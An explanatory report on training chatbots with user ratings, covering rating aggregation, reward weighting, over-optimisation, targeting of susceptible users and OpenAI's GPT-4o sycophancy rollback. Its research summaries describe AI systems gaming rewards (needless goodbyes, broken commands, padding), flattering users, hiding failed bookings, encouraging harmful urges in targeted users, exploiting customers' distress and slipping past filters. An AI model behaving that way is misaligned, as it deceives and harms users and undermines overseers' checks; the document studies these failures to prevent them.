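Bridging is designed to filter out answers that please one camp at the other's expense. Flattery can please everyone. Suppose a company sorts its chatbot's answers to political questions into three types and pools the ratings for each. Some answers repeat left-wing slogans, some tell users that they are right whatever they believe, and some correct a myth that is popular on the right. As before, there are eight raters on the left for every two on the right:

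| | Left | Right | Mean | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing slogans | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Correction of the myth | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Flattery | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Bridging correctly moves the slogans from first place to last, but it also ranks flattery first. The mean ranked flattery last, below the correction. Bridging penalises the correction because the formula lowers the score of any response that divides people, whether it is a slogan or a fact.

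Flattery scores so well here partly because the two sides are rating different answers. A left-wing user reads that taxes on the rich should go up, a right-wing user reads that they should come down, and both are pleased. If the company showed each answer to both sides, the flattering answers would divide raters just as the slogans do, and would score lower. A company that uses bridging on political answers should therefore have opposed raters judge the same text, as X does, rather than pool ratings by type of answer.

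Counting only agreement between opposed groups doesn't help with personal flattery. Left-wing and right-wing raters have no reason to disagree about an answer that calls a user's furious message to their sister perfectly fair, or one that tells a new writer that a muddled plot is brilliant. In the formula, w is close to 0 for such answers, and all the approval goes into s.

Having other people rate these answers might still help, since they aren't the ones being flattered. There is a hint of this in Meta's data, where Arena voters, who judge answers to their own questions, favoured agreement with invalid moral claims and Community Alignment's annotators didn't. But if outsiders are better judges of flattery, a plain average of their ratings would already reflect that, and bridging would add nothing.

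Bridging also doesn't protect against a mistake that both sides share, such as the false claim about the helmet. The rival with 200 fake ratings could get around bridging just by using accounts that don't all lean the same way.

The formula may not find political camps among chatbot users. It finds the division that best explains the ratings, which on X is usually political. Among chatbot users, the division might be between people who prefer short answers and people who prefer long ones. Bridging would then favour answers of medium length and do nothing about political slant. Selvam and colleagues raise a similar concern that adding more viewpoint dimensions to Community Notes might lead the formula to bridge differences in writing style, tone or humour. A company could avoid this by asking its panel members about their politics and assigning their viewpoints in advance, but it would then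 have to decide which disagreements matter.

Agreement between camps isn't the right goal for many answers. People who like puns and people who hate them don't need to share a joke, and a chatbot that only told jokes both groups accepted would be dull. Bridging makes more sense for a summary of the arguments over a new tax, where one answer may have to serve everybody. Even then, someone should check the facts before the panel votes. In the table, this check would remove the flattering answers that endorse the myth, so the correction would no longer need to be more popular than they are.

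## Setting how strongly ratings shape the model

Once a company has combined many people's ratings into a score, it must decide how much the score should influence the chatbot. It also wants the chatbot to be accurate, safe and good at following instructions, and it often has a separate reward model for each of these goals. It can add the ratings score as one more reward, or it can give the ratings less influence, for instance by using them to find problems for engineers to fix.

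### Why adding a reward weakens the others

The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum:

total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Adding a reward weakens the influence of the others, because a training run has a limited number of updates and a penalty normally keeps the new model close to the old one. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and each gets updates in proportion to its weight. Adding user ratings with a weight of 0.3 raises the total to 1.3, so the share for helpfulness falls from 70% to 54% and the share for safety from 30% to 23%, even though their weights haven't changed. This happens even if the goals never conflict, and conflict makes the loss worse. OpenAI suspects that something similar happened in the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users.

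The weights also don't reliably control how much each reward counts unless the rewards are on the same scale. If helpfulness scores differ by 0.25 between two answers and predicted ratings by 0.007, the ratings will hardly matter even with equal weights. *GDPO* (2026) deals with this by rescaling each reward separately before adding them.

Giving a quality more weight in training doesn't reliably improve it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave extra weight to semantic quality, and one model scored slightly lower on it than without the extra weight. A company therefore has to try several weights and measure the results.

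### Meta's experiment with hearts

Han and colleagues did this with heart reactions to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose hearts partly because users who left them tended to keep using the chatbot. When the share of messages a user gave a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back.

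The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They averaged its scores for each version's answers to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when real users tried each version. None of the ten had been trained to earn hearts, so the test couldn't show whether the reward model would still predict hearts accurately for a version that had been.

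They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, identical except for the weight on hearts, and showed each to users for at least a million prompts:

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

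Hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The 28% increase is a real effect, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way, though that margin is probably somewhat too narrow because it treats messages from the same person as independent. The increase amounts to 280 extra hearts per million messages. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, that would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between reward-model scores are meaningful. The scores dropped by 0.07 and 0.25, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 52% and 56% of the time. The first loss is therefore small, and the second is noticeable.

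The goodbyes are the clearest case of *reward hacking*, raising the score through features that correlate with high ratings but don't make the answer better. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received a heart. The most heavily trained version said goodbye to people who had typed gibberish, then said it again when they typed more. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

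But goodbyes can explain little of the increase in hearts. The strongest version used "bye" in about 21,000 more messages per million. If each of those had twice the usual chance of a heart, they would account for about 20 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, since hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. If so, a filter that removed every needless "bye" would have left most of the change in place.

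The training worked in the sense that real people gave more hearts, as the reward model predicted. But the trained model became less helpful, which hearts don't measure well, and predicting hearts more accurately wouldn't have prevented this.

### When the predicted rating stops being a guide

Training can also fail through *over-optimisation*, in which the predicted rating keeps rising after performance on the real aim has begun to fall. This happens because the reward model, which predicts the ratings, learns from answers people have already rated, while training pushes the chatbot towards answers nobody has rated. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that accurate predictions on the old answers don't guarantee good behaviour on the new ones.

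Suppose people like some warmth in an answer but find too much of it annoying. The reward model has only seen answers with a warmth of 0 or 1, and it has learned that each unit of warmth adds 3 points:

| Warmth | Predicted rating | Real rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 |

The prediction fits all the company's data perfectly. Training improves the chatbot until warmth reaches 2, then makes it worse, but the predicted rating doesn't show this change.

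This rise and fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so the error does no harm. Damage comes from errors that favour particular kinds of answer, such as the biases in user signals towards flattery and friendly endings.

More ratings delay the fall, but not by much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, build on a 2023 experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which a reward model stood in for people and supplied the "real" ratings. Real reward first rose with the square root of the distance between the trained model and its starting point, then stalled or fell. Aouad and colleagues work out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data:

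gain ≈ σ√(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

Here K is the model's distance from its starting point, M is the number of comparisons in the data, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and σ is how much answers vary in quality. Once K exceeds log(pM), moving the model further brings no real improvement and risks over-optimisation. If p is 1, increasing the data from one million comparisons to ten million raises the useful distance by 17% and the gain in quality by only 8%.

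In the experiments, the best real reward followed this pattern closely as the data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers picked the best of many answers instead of training a chatbot, and a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences, so the formula still needs testing with human preferences.

Accuracy can start to fall very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions for 476 steps. Between steps 15 and 45, the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 test questions dropped from 50% to 33%. By the end, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and legal jargon, and its accuracy on a larger test was 43 points lower than before training. The reward didn't come from users, but a chatbot trained on user ratings can similarly learn to seem helpful when it isn't.

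Version 12 of the character chatbot that Nie and colleagues built at Meta is an example from a live product. Before each release, they measured how often a reward model rated the new version's answer higher than the old one's. This win rate was usually between 50% and 65% on users' conversations for successful versions. Version 12 reached 70.7%, but in the A/B test, engaged users chatted 2.9% less and the share of people engaging barely moved (+0.05%). The previous version had raised these measures by 18.2% and 4.5%.

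One warning sign had been that version 12 won only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing, so its reward model scores had improved on one kind of conversation and worsened on another. It also used far more emoji. Nie and colleagues now keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and treat a wide gap between the two measures as a sign of trouble. Engagement rose again in the next three versions, but the team had also changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce emoji, so the cap may not explain all of the increase.

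Meta based its main reward on annotators' judgements, so over-optimisation isn't limited to user ratings. Still, this failure was part of the reason Nie and colleagues did not use predicted user reactions as a direct reward.

### Four ways to use ratings

A company can use ratings to find faults, select training examples, decide which models to release, reward the model directly, or do several of these.

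Using ratings to find faults is the safest approach, because engineers read the complaints and decide what to change. GitHub did this with a Copilot model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Developers complained that it interrupted too often, so the team added training examples where the right response was to suggest nothing, and adjusted when suggestions appear. The model released that May showed 18.8% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 23.2% higher. Meta likewise collected live conversations in which its characters answered Hindi speakers in English. After targeted training, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. But this approach takes time, and engineers can fix only the faults they notice and understand.

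GitHub's result is close to the 21% fewer suggestions and 28% higher acceptance rate that Jackson and colleagues got at Cursor by rewarding Tab directly. If both companies count acceptance per suggestion shown, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed in either case (0.812 × 1.232 = 1.00 and 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit was fewer useless interruptions, and GitHub achieved it without using acceptance as a reward. The products and their starting points differ, so these results can't establish which method is better, but they do show that such a gain is possible without direct reward.

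Selecting examples gives ratings more influence. The chatbot writes several answers to the same prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the company trains the chatbot on those answers. This limits reward hacking, because the reward model can choose only among answers the chatbot already writes. Nie and colleagues use predicted user reactions this way, to help rank candidate answers. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system for writing push notifications that similarly uses its reward model only to choose between finished notifications. The team chose this because people click more when a notification mentions a celebrity or a specific number, and training directly on clicks could amplify this until the model made things up.

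The most direct comparison comes from a mental-health chatbot called Ash. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) combined 26 predictions of user behaviour into one reward, then used it both for direct reinforcement learning and to select training examples. In simulated conversations, both methods raised the predicted chance that a user would return by more than 7 percentage points. Direct reinforcement learning took about seventeen times as much computing, and it lengthened the chatbot's messages from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. It also increased signs that users were disengaging by 3.3 points, compared with 0.5 for the best version trained on selected examples.

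Selection can still fail. With one training formula, the chatbot ended up repeating a filler word, yet its predicted return was 7 points higher.

Using ratings to decide on releases does not train the model to write higher-rated answers. The 0.95 correlation in Meta's heart experiment supports this use, and Han and colleagues recommend it alongside checks on helpfulness, facts and safety. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidate models over one summer and released none, because none was strong enough to replace the May model. Predicted hearts are most trustworthy when the candidates haven't been trained on them. If a company trains on predicted hearts and then checks them before release, it is testing the model on the same measure it trained the model to raise.

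Live ratings avoid that problem, but they depend on which questions users ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that a new model can do better in an A/B test because it leads users to ask things it handles well, even if its answer to any given question is no better.

Rewarding the model directly makes the fullest use of ratings and carries the most risk. The best results come from products where users soon find out whether the output was good. Jackson and colleagues report that when they trained Cursor's Composer on users' responses, 2.28% more of its edits stayed in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) found that training a video recommender on users' actual behaviour raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training on a reward model's predictions. This is some evidence that removing the reward model removes errors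 that training would otherwise exploit, though watch time doesn't measure whether users were glad they watched.

Composer learned to exploit its reward even when it was trained with real users. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward to fix this. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes an early version of another Copilot model that padded code with comments. GitHub had also found that optimising for acceptance rates could favour short, simple suggestions, so it began measuring how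 much accepted code people kept.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the rewards come from real users, because people trying to get work done notice it. This is convincing for code that doesn't run, but much less so for flattery, since the flattered user is often the least likely to complain.

### Adding ratings or setting a floor

If a company does use ratings as a reward, combining them with other scores in a weighted sum lets the model trade some correctness for points elsewhere. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that this is possible because each part of the sum adds to the reward whether or not the answer is correct.

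Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and predicted hearts 0.3. A useful answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts, while a cheerful goodbye scores 0.6 and 1.0:

useful answer: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69
cheerful goodbye: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.72

The goodbye wins. If hearts count only when helpfulness is at least 0.8, the useful answer still scores 0.69, but the goodbye drops to 0.42. Hearts can still decide between two answers that are both helpful enough, but they can't raise the score of an answer below the threshold. A stricter option, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls lexicographic, uses the lower-priority reward only to break ties.

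Han and colleagues suggest such a floor as a remedy for the goodbyes but didn't test it. *FACES* (2026), on chatbots for emotional support, uses a related design because in a plain sum, high marks for understanding the user's feelings could hide an ineffective reply. The logic is sound, but no one seems to have published a test comparing sums with floors on public ratings.

A floor is also only as reliable as the measure it uses. Anthropic's reward model would have been a poor basis for one because it didn't filter out harmful answers. To prevent flattery, the company would need a floor based on a specific measure of inappropriate agreement with the user.

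Mixing many signals can also keep any one from dominating. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded only signs that the user agreed with the chatbot, predicted return rose almost as much as with all 26 signals (1.47 points against 1.54), but users wrote shorter messages and revealed less distress. Rewarding long messages led users to ruminate. The 26-signal mix largely avoided both problems. The researchers then released a model trained on examples selected with that mix. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share who returned after a week rose by 2.6 percentage points. But the researchers chose the weights by hand, and users may return to a mental-health app without getting better.

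### Knowing when to stop

Stopping early is the simplest protection against over-optimisation. In the warmth example, a company that stopped at 2 would get all the benefit and none of the harm. The legal model, version 12 and the heart experiment also support stopping early. In the heart experiment, a weight of 0.1 produced roughly a third of the extra hearts and less than a third of the loss in helpfulness.

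The company can't tell when to stop training by watching the predicted rating, because that keeps rising. It needs a measure that the model isn't trained to raise, such as annotators' judgments of a fresh sample of answers every few hundred steps, or the scores from a second reward model trained on different conversations. Version 12's poor win rate on internal conversations was a warning from such a measure.

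Taking small steps and collecting new ratings between them also helps. When Nie and colleagues trained on prompts from the latest model's conversations instead of older ones, engaged users chatted 10.6% more. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, although each round helps less than the last. In the warmth example, new ratings of answers at 2 and 3 would train the reward model to penalise too much warmth, which people dislike.

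New ratings can't reveal the harm in flattery that users enjoy, so the company would have to check the model's answers directly to know when to stop pushing the model toward higher ratings.

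## Preventing the model from exploiting easily influenced users

Giving ratings a small weight limits how much they change a chatbot overall, but the change can still be concentrated on a few users. A chatbot reads the whole conversation before it answers, sometimes along with notes saved from earlier ones, so it can learn to answer different people differently. If some users rate bad advice highly and the rest don't, training on ratings can teach the chatbot to give bad advice only to the users who rate it highly.

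### Why singling people out pays

Suppose users sometimes tell a chatbot about a harmful wish, such as betting the rent money, and half of them approve when it answers carefully. If it encourages them instead, approval rises from 0.5 to 0.9 among a susceptible 2% of users and drops from 0.5 to 0.3 among the other 98%. Average approval then changes by:

encouraging everyone: 0.02 × 0.4 − 0.98 × 0.2 = −0.188
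encouraging only the 2%: 0.02 × 0.4 = +0.008

Training therefore pushes the model towards encouraging only the people who like encouragement, rather than everyone. Overall approval rises from 50% to 50.8%. In an A/B test with 10,000 ratings of each version, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, so the company would probably see no clear change, and any change it did see would look like an improvement. But among the roughly 200 ratings from susceptible users, approval would rise by 40 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

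The model can exploit susceptible users without identifying them with certainty. If p is the probability that a user is susceptible, the average gain from encouragement is 0.4p − 0.2(1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third. Only one user in 50 is susceptible, so a clue has to be about 25 times as common among susceptible users as among others to raise p that far. One vague remark probably isn't enough, but a long conversation or a saved profile contains many clues.

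Changing the aggregation rule doesn't help while each answer has only one rater. When the model encourages only the 2% of users who are easily influenced, their approval is 0.9 and everyone else's is still 0.5, so even a rule that protects the least satisfied group doesn't penalize this. Having a random panel of users judge the same answers would help. Only about 31% of the panel would approve of the encouragement (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3), so the careful answer would score higher.

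### Four settings with simulated users

Williams and colleagues tested in 2024 whether training leads a model to this strategy. They used a language model to generate roughly 130,000 opening situations. Starting from these, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, talked to users simulated by other language models, which scored its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-scoring sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-scoring sixteenth thumbs-down, trained Llama on both groups with KTO, and repeated this with the updated model until the scores levelled off.

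| Setting | What the simulated users did | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Described a harmful urge, such as gambling or violence, and liked encouragement | To encourage the urge, sometimes with advice on how to act on it |
| Bookings | Asked for a ticket, room or table, and disliked hearing about errors | To hide that the booking had failed, or talk the user out of it |
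| Risky acts | Asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Asked questions that revealed their political leanings | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The booking system always failed, but users couldn't see this. The chatbot could say that the flight was booked and get a good rating before anyone found out.

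The original model almost always behaved well, except in some answers about risky acts. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was considering taking medicine from work to sell for ticket money. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

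In those runs every user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy because many people would rather hear a difficult truth. The researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Notes on each user implied either that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which marked them as susceptible, or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving properly with everyone else.

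In a post about the work, Williams and colleagues say that susceptible users got almost the same amount of harmful advice whether they were a large or small share of all users. They argue that the number of such users matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data. Similarly, fake ratings on a rare subject can influence a model even if they are a small share of all ratings.

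Deleting the notes about users doesn't solve the problem. In follow-up tests, half the users were susceptible and the researchers varied the clues:

- With no notes but fairly obvious signs in the user's message, the chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- With only faint signs, it struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
- With identical opening messages, it had to work out the difference during the conversation. It gave harmful advice in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.
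- With notes that differed only in favourite colour, it learned to target the users who liked red.

The model also learned faster in the colour test than in the one with gullible users. The researchers suspect that calling a user gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful at first.

### Why filters and standard tests fell short

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing in public datasets that teach safe behaviour. This made little difference, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data.

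They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. They tried several versions, including one that scored harm on a five-point scale and one that turned the harmful conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and none solved the problem.

In therapy and politics, the filter flagged most of the harmful answers, and by the end of therapy training it was rejecting almost all of the chatbot's conversations. But the chatbot still learned from the conversations that passed. Among these milder answers, slightly more encouraging ones got higher ratings, so training kept making the chatbot more encouraging, until it gave answers the filter would reject. The filter could still be useful in these two settings for checking answers before users see them, since the conversations it passed were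 much less harmful than average.

In conversations about bookings and risky acts, the filter missed subtler manipulation. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the failed bookings and that hiding an error was deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and started discouraging users from booking instead. When one user wanted tickets for an international film festival, the chatbot replied that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because removing one trick leaves the reward for finding another.

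Standard tests mostly missed the damage too. The researchers tested for toxic language and two kinds of sycophancy: changing an answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one, and praising a poem or an argument more when the user likes it. Scores often barely moved, even for chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched the original model's. The test questions contain no sign of a susceptible user, so they never trigger the behaviour. Adding safety data improved the therapy chatbot's scores without making it much safer.

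Reading the model's reasoning isn't a reliable check either. When the researchers had a therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, that reasoning nearly always described the harmful advice as good for the user.

### Does this happen outside a simulation?

No real people took part in the experiments. Williams and colleagues defend this by saying that testing on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They also argue that the 2% result makes the realism of the average user less important, because a small minority who would reward harmful answers is enough to cause the problem. They suggest several reasons why some people would reward such answers, such as wanting validation, rating before the consequences arrive, and not seeing what the chatbot did.

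This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be. The simulated users rewarded bad advice more reliably than real people probably do. The selection of conversations may also have magnified the minority's influence, because only the top 6.25% counted as thumbs-up. If susceptible users gave the highest scores, 2% of users could have supplied almost a third of the positive examples. The ratings were also the chatbot's only reward, whereas companies usually use several.

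Some settings also rewarded harm by design. The simulated booking system failed every time, which real ones don't, and in the advice setting users who took the risky action had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The researchers accept this and say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. A company therefore can't use the results to estimate how many of its users its chatbot would mistreat.

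The harmful behaviour also increased in three Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, still small by current standards. Williams and colleagues expect stronger training methods to produce more effective manipulation, but a larger model may also have better safety training, so it could be more or less harmful.

Newer models can adapt to signs of weakness when doing so serves a goal they've been given. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden sales goals, such as getting an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. They sent pairs of messages that differed in one sentence, which said, for example, either that money was very tight or that it wasn't an issue. Twelve models used the customer's distress or money worries to push the sale. In the nine open models, the goal increased this exploitation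 by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for those who weren't, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers than for calm ones.

The models differed widely. The newest Gemini model tested had gaps of about 20 points for both money and anxiety, while GPT-6.1-sol almost never pursued the sales goal. The experiment shows that many current models could target users this way, but that targeting isn't inevitable. It doesn't show that training on ratings causes targeting, because the goal came from an instruction.

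Saved profiles can also make models more agreeable. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph description of an invented user before that user's message, all 14 models they tested wrongly agreed with the user more often, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else had little effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) likewise associates memory profiles with increases of 16% to 45% in three models, but finds no increase in GPT 5.1. Neither study tested whether ratings were the cause.

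*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did train models for approval, though again from simulated people. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. They measured deception across whole audiences, so their results support the general worry about training for approval more than the specific worry about targeting easily influenced users.

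The best evidence on real users is still Anthropic's study of Claude, *Who's in Charge?*, which found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. This doesn't show that Claude was targeting vulnerable people, because they may bring up riskier subjects. Williams and colleagues point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. That is suggestive, but there are only a handful of such cases. No one appears to have published an experiment that trained a chatbot on real users' ratings and then tested whether it targeted vulnerable users.

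### Looking at users separately

To detect targeting, a company can break down its results by type of user. It should check the quality of the answers as well as approval, because approval rises among the people being exploited. If thumbs-up ratings jump unusually among people who mention debt, addiction or having nobody else to talk to, the company has reason to read those conversations. It can sort conversations for this purpose without permanently labeling anyone.

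Whoever judges the answers also needs to know about the user. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (*Safe for Whom?*, 2025) had an AI judge score health and money advice from three leading chatbots on a seven-point safety scale. The judge gave the answers about 5 without information about the user, but about 3 when it also read the profile of a highly vulnerable user. The gap remained even when the user's question included several personal details, so a company can't rely on users to mention everything that matters. The exact scores depend on the judge, which the researchers hadn't formally checked against human experts.

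*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses the same approach for real conversations, scoring each answer with and without the user's accumulated profile. *WildSEEK* (2026) instead gives the model only the question and checks whether the answer would be safe for groups such as children and people in financial difficulty. This is a sensible check on a chatbot's default behaviour, but it would miss one that changes its advice after reading a saved profile.

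### Changing one sentence at a time

The most direct test for targeting is to send the old and new versions of the chatbot pairs of messages that are identical except for one sign of vulnerability. The company can adapt the measure that Jiang and colleagues used for sales goals:

targeting = change in harmful answers with the sign − change without it

Suppose that after training on ratings, the chatbot encourages gambling in 30% of its answers to users who say they always follow its advice, up from 2%. For users who say they make up their own minds, the figure rises from 2% to 3%. Targeting is the difference between the two increases, 28 − 1 = 27 percentage points. Subtracting the second increase removes any effect that training had on both groups equally.

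The company should repeat the test with the sign placed in a saved profile and with it spread over several messages, since the simulated chatbot could use both. Choosing which signs to test is difficult because the model may respond to one that nobody would think of, such as a user's favourite colour. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting the model's answers to the kinds of conversation it trained on, which only the company can do. If annotators find harmful answers with high ratings, the company can look for what the users who received them have in common and build new pairs of messages from it.

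Automated judges need checking too. In the sales experiment, general-purpose AI judges told exploitation from ordinary sales talk with at most 62% accuracy on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Specially trained detectors reached 83% when they could read the customer's message as well as the reply. But they did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training data and missed more exploitation when the customer really was vulnerable. Jiang and colleagues think this may be because a sentence that comforts a worried customer uses many of the same words as one that exploits the worry.

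### Leaving some ratings out of training

A company can also exclude all ratings from sensitive conversations, such as those about addiction, so that those ratings don't train the chatbot to be more or less encouraging. The filter that failed removed only the worst answers, and the remaining ratings still rewarded slightly more encouragement.

An audience member at Carroll's talk asked about a narrower version that would identify susceptible users and exclude only them. Carroll thought this might be possible, because the trained model could sometimes name the traits it was responding to, but had no tested method. Missing even a small share of these users could be a problem. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 300 means about 330,000 conversations with severely vulnerable people. If people rate 2% of conversations, as in Google's coding assistant, about 6,600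 of those are rated each day. A detector that catches 90% of them would still miss about 660. Only some of those people would reward bad advice, but their ratings would add up over time. Dropping whole subjects is cruder but doesn't depend on identifying vulnerable users.

The company also loses honest ratings this way, including those from people who found the chatbot cold or preachy when they needed help. It can still read their complaints and have annotators with relevant training judge the answers. The model also usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can't tailor the answer to that person's weaknesses.

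Dropping sensitive subjects wouldn't have fixed the failed bookings. Those users weren't unusually gullible, and anyone who couldn't see the error might have believed the chatbot. The company's own logs record whether the booking went through, which is better evidence than the rating. The company can label every false claim of success 0, however happy the user was, and do the same when the chatbot hides a failure by changing the subject.

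Harmful behavior learned on one subject can also appear on another. In the simulations, a chatbot trained only to give advice on risky acts also lied about bookings. A company that ignores ratings from conversations about addiction should therefore still test how its chatbot talks to people with addictions, because it could have learned from ratings on other subjects to tell people what they want to hear.

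## Deciding whether a model trained on ratings can be released

The best-documented case of mistakenly releasing a model trained on ratings is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which was then the default model in ChatGPT and its 500 million weekly users. The update made the model so flattering and agreeable that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better memory of earlier conversations and fresher training data. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own.

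The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving. Late that night, engineers tried to limit the damage by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model gets before every conversation. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

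OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer, more cautious account on 2 May, OpenAI said that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company called its account an early assessment and didn't blame the thumbs ratings alone.

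Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) are more direct in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI's teams traced the flattery to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account describes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it's hard to say how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

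### Four checks that let it through

OpenAI had four main kinds of check before a release, and none of them stopped this one:

| Check | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed prompts | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good results |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | High scores |
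| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels to talk to | Something seemed slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users liked it |

None of the offline tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The safety tests mostly covered users trying to attack someone, rather than users seeking praise for a terrible business plan.

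Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* mentions that an outside developer, Tim Duffy, had already built another, called syco-bench.

The experts came closest to stopping the release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers narrowed many candidate versions to a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. But the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH prolonged conversations and praised the user too much. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

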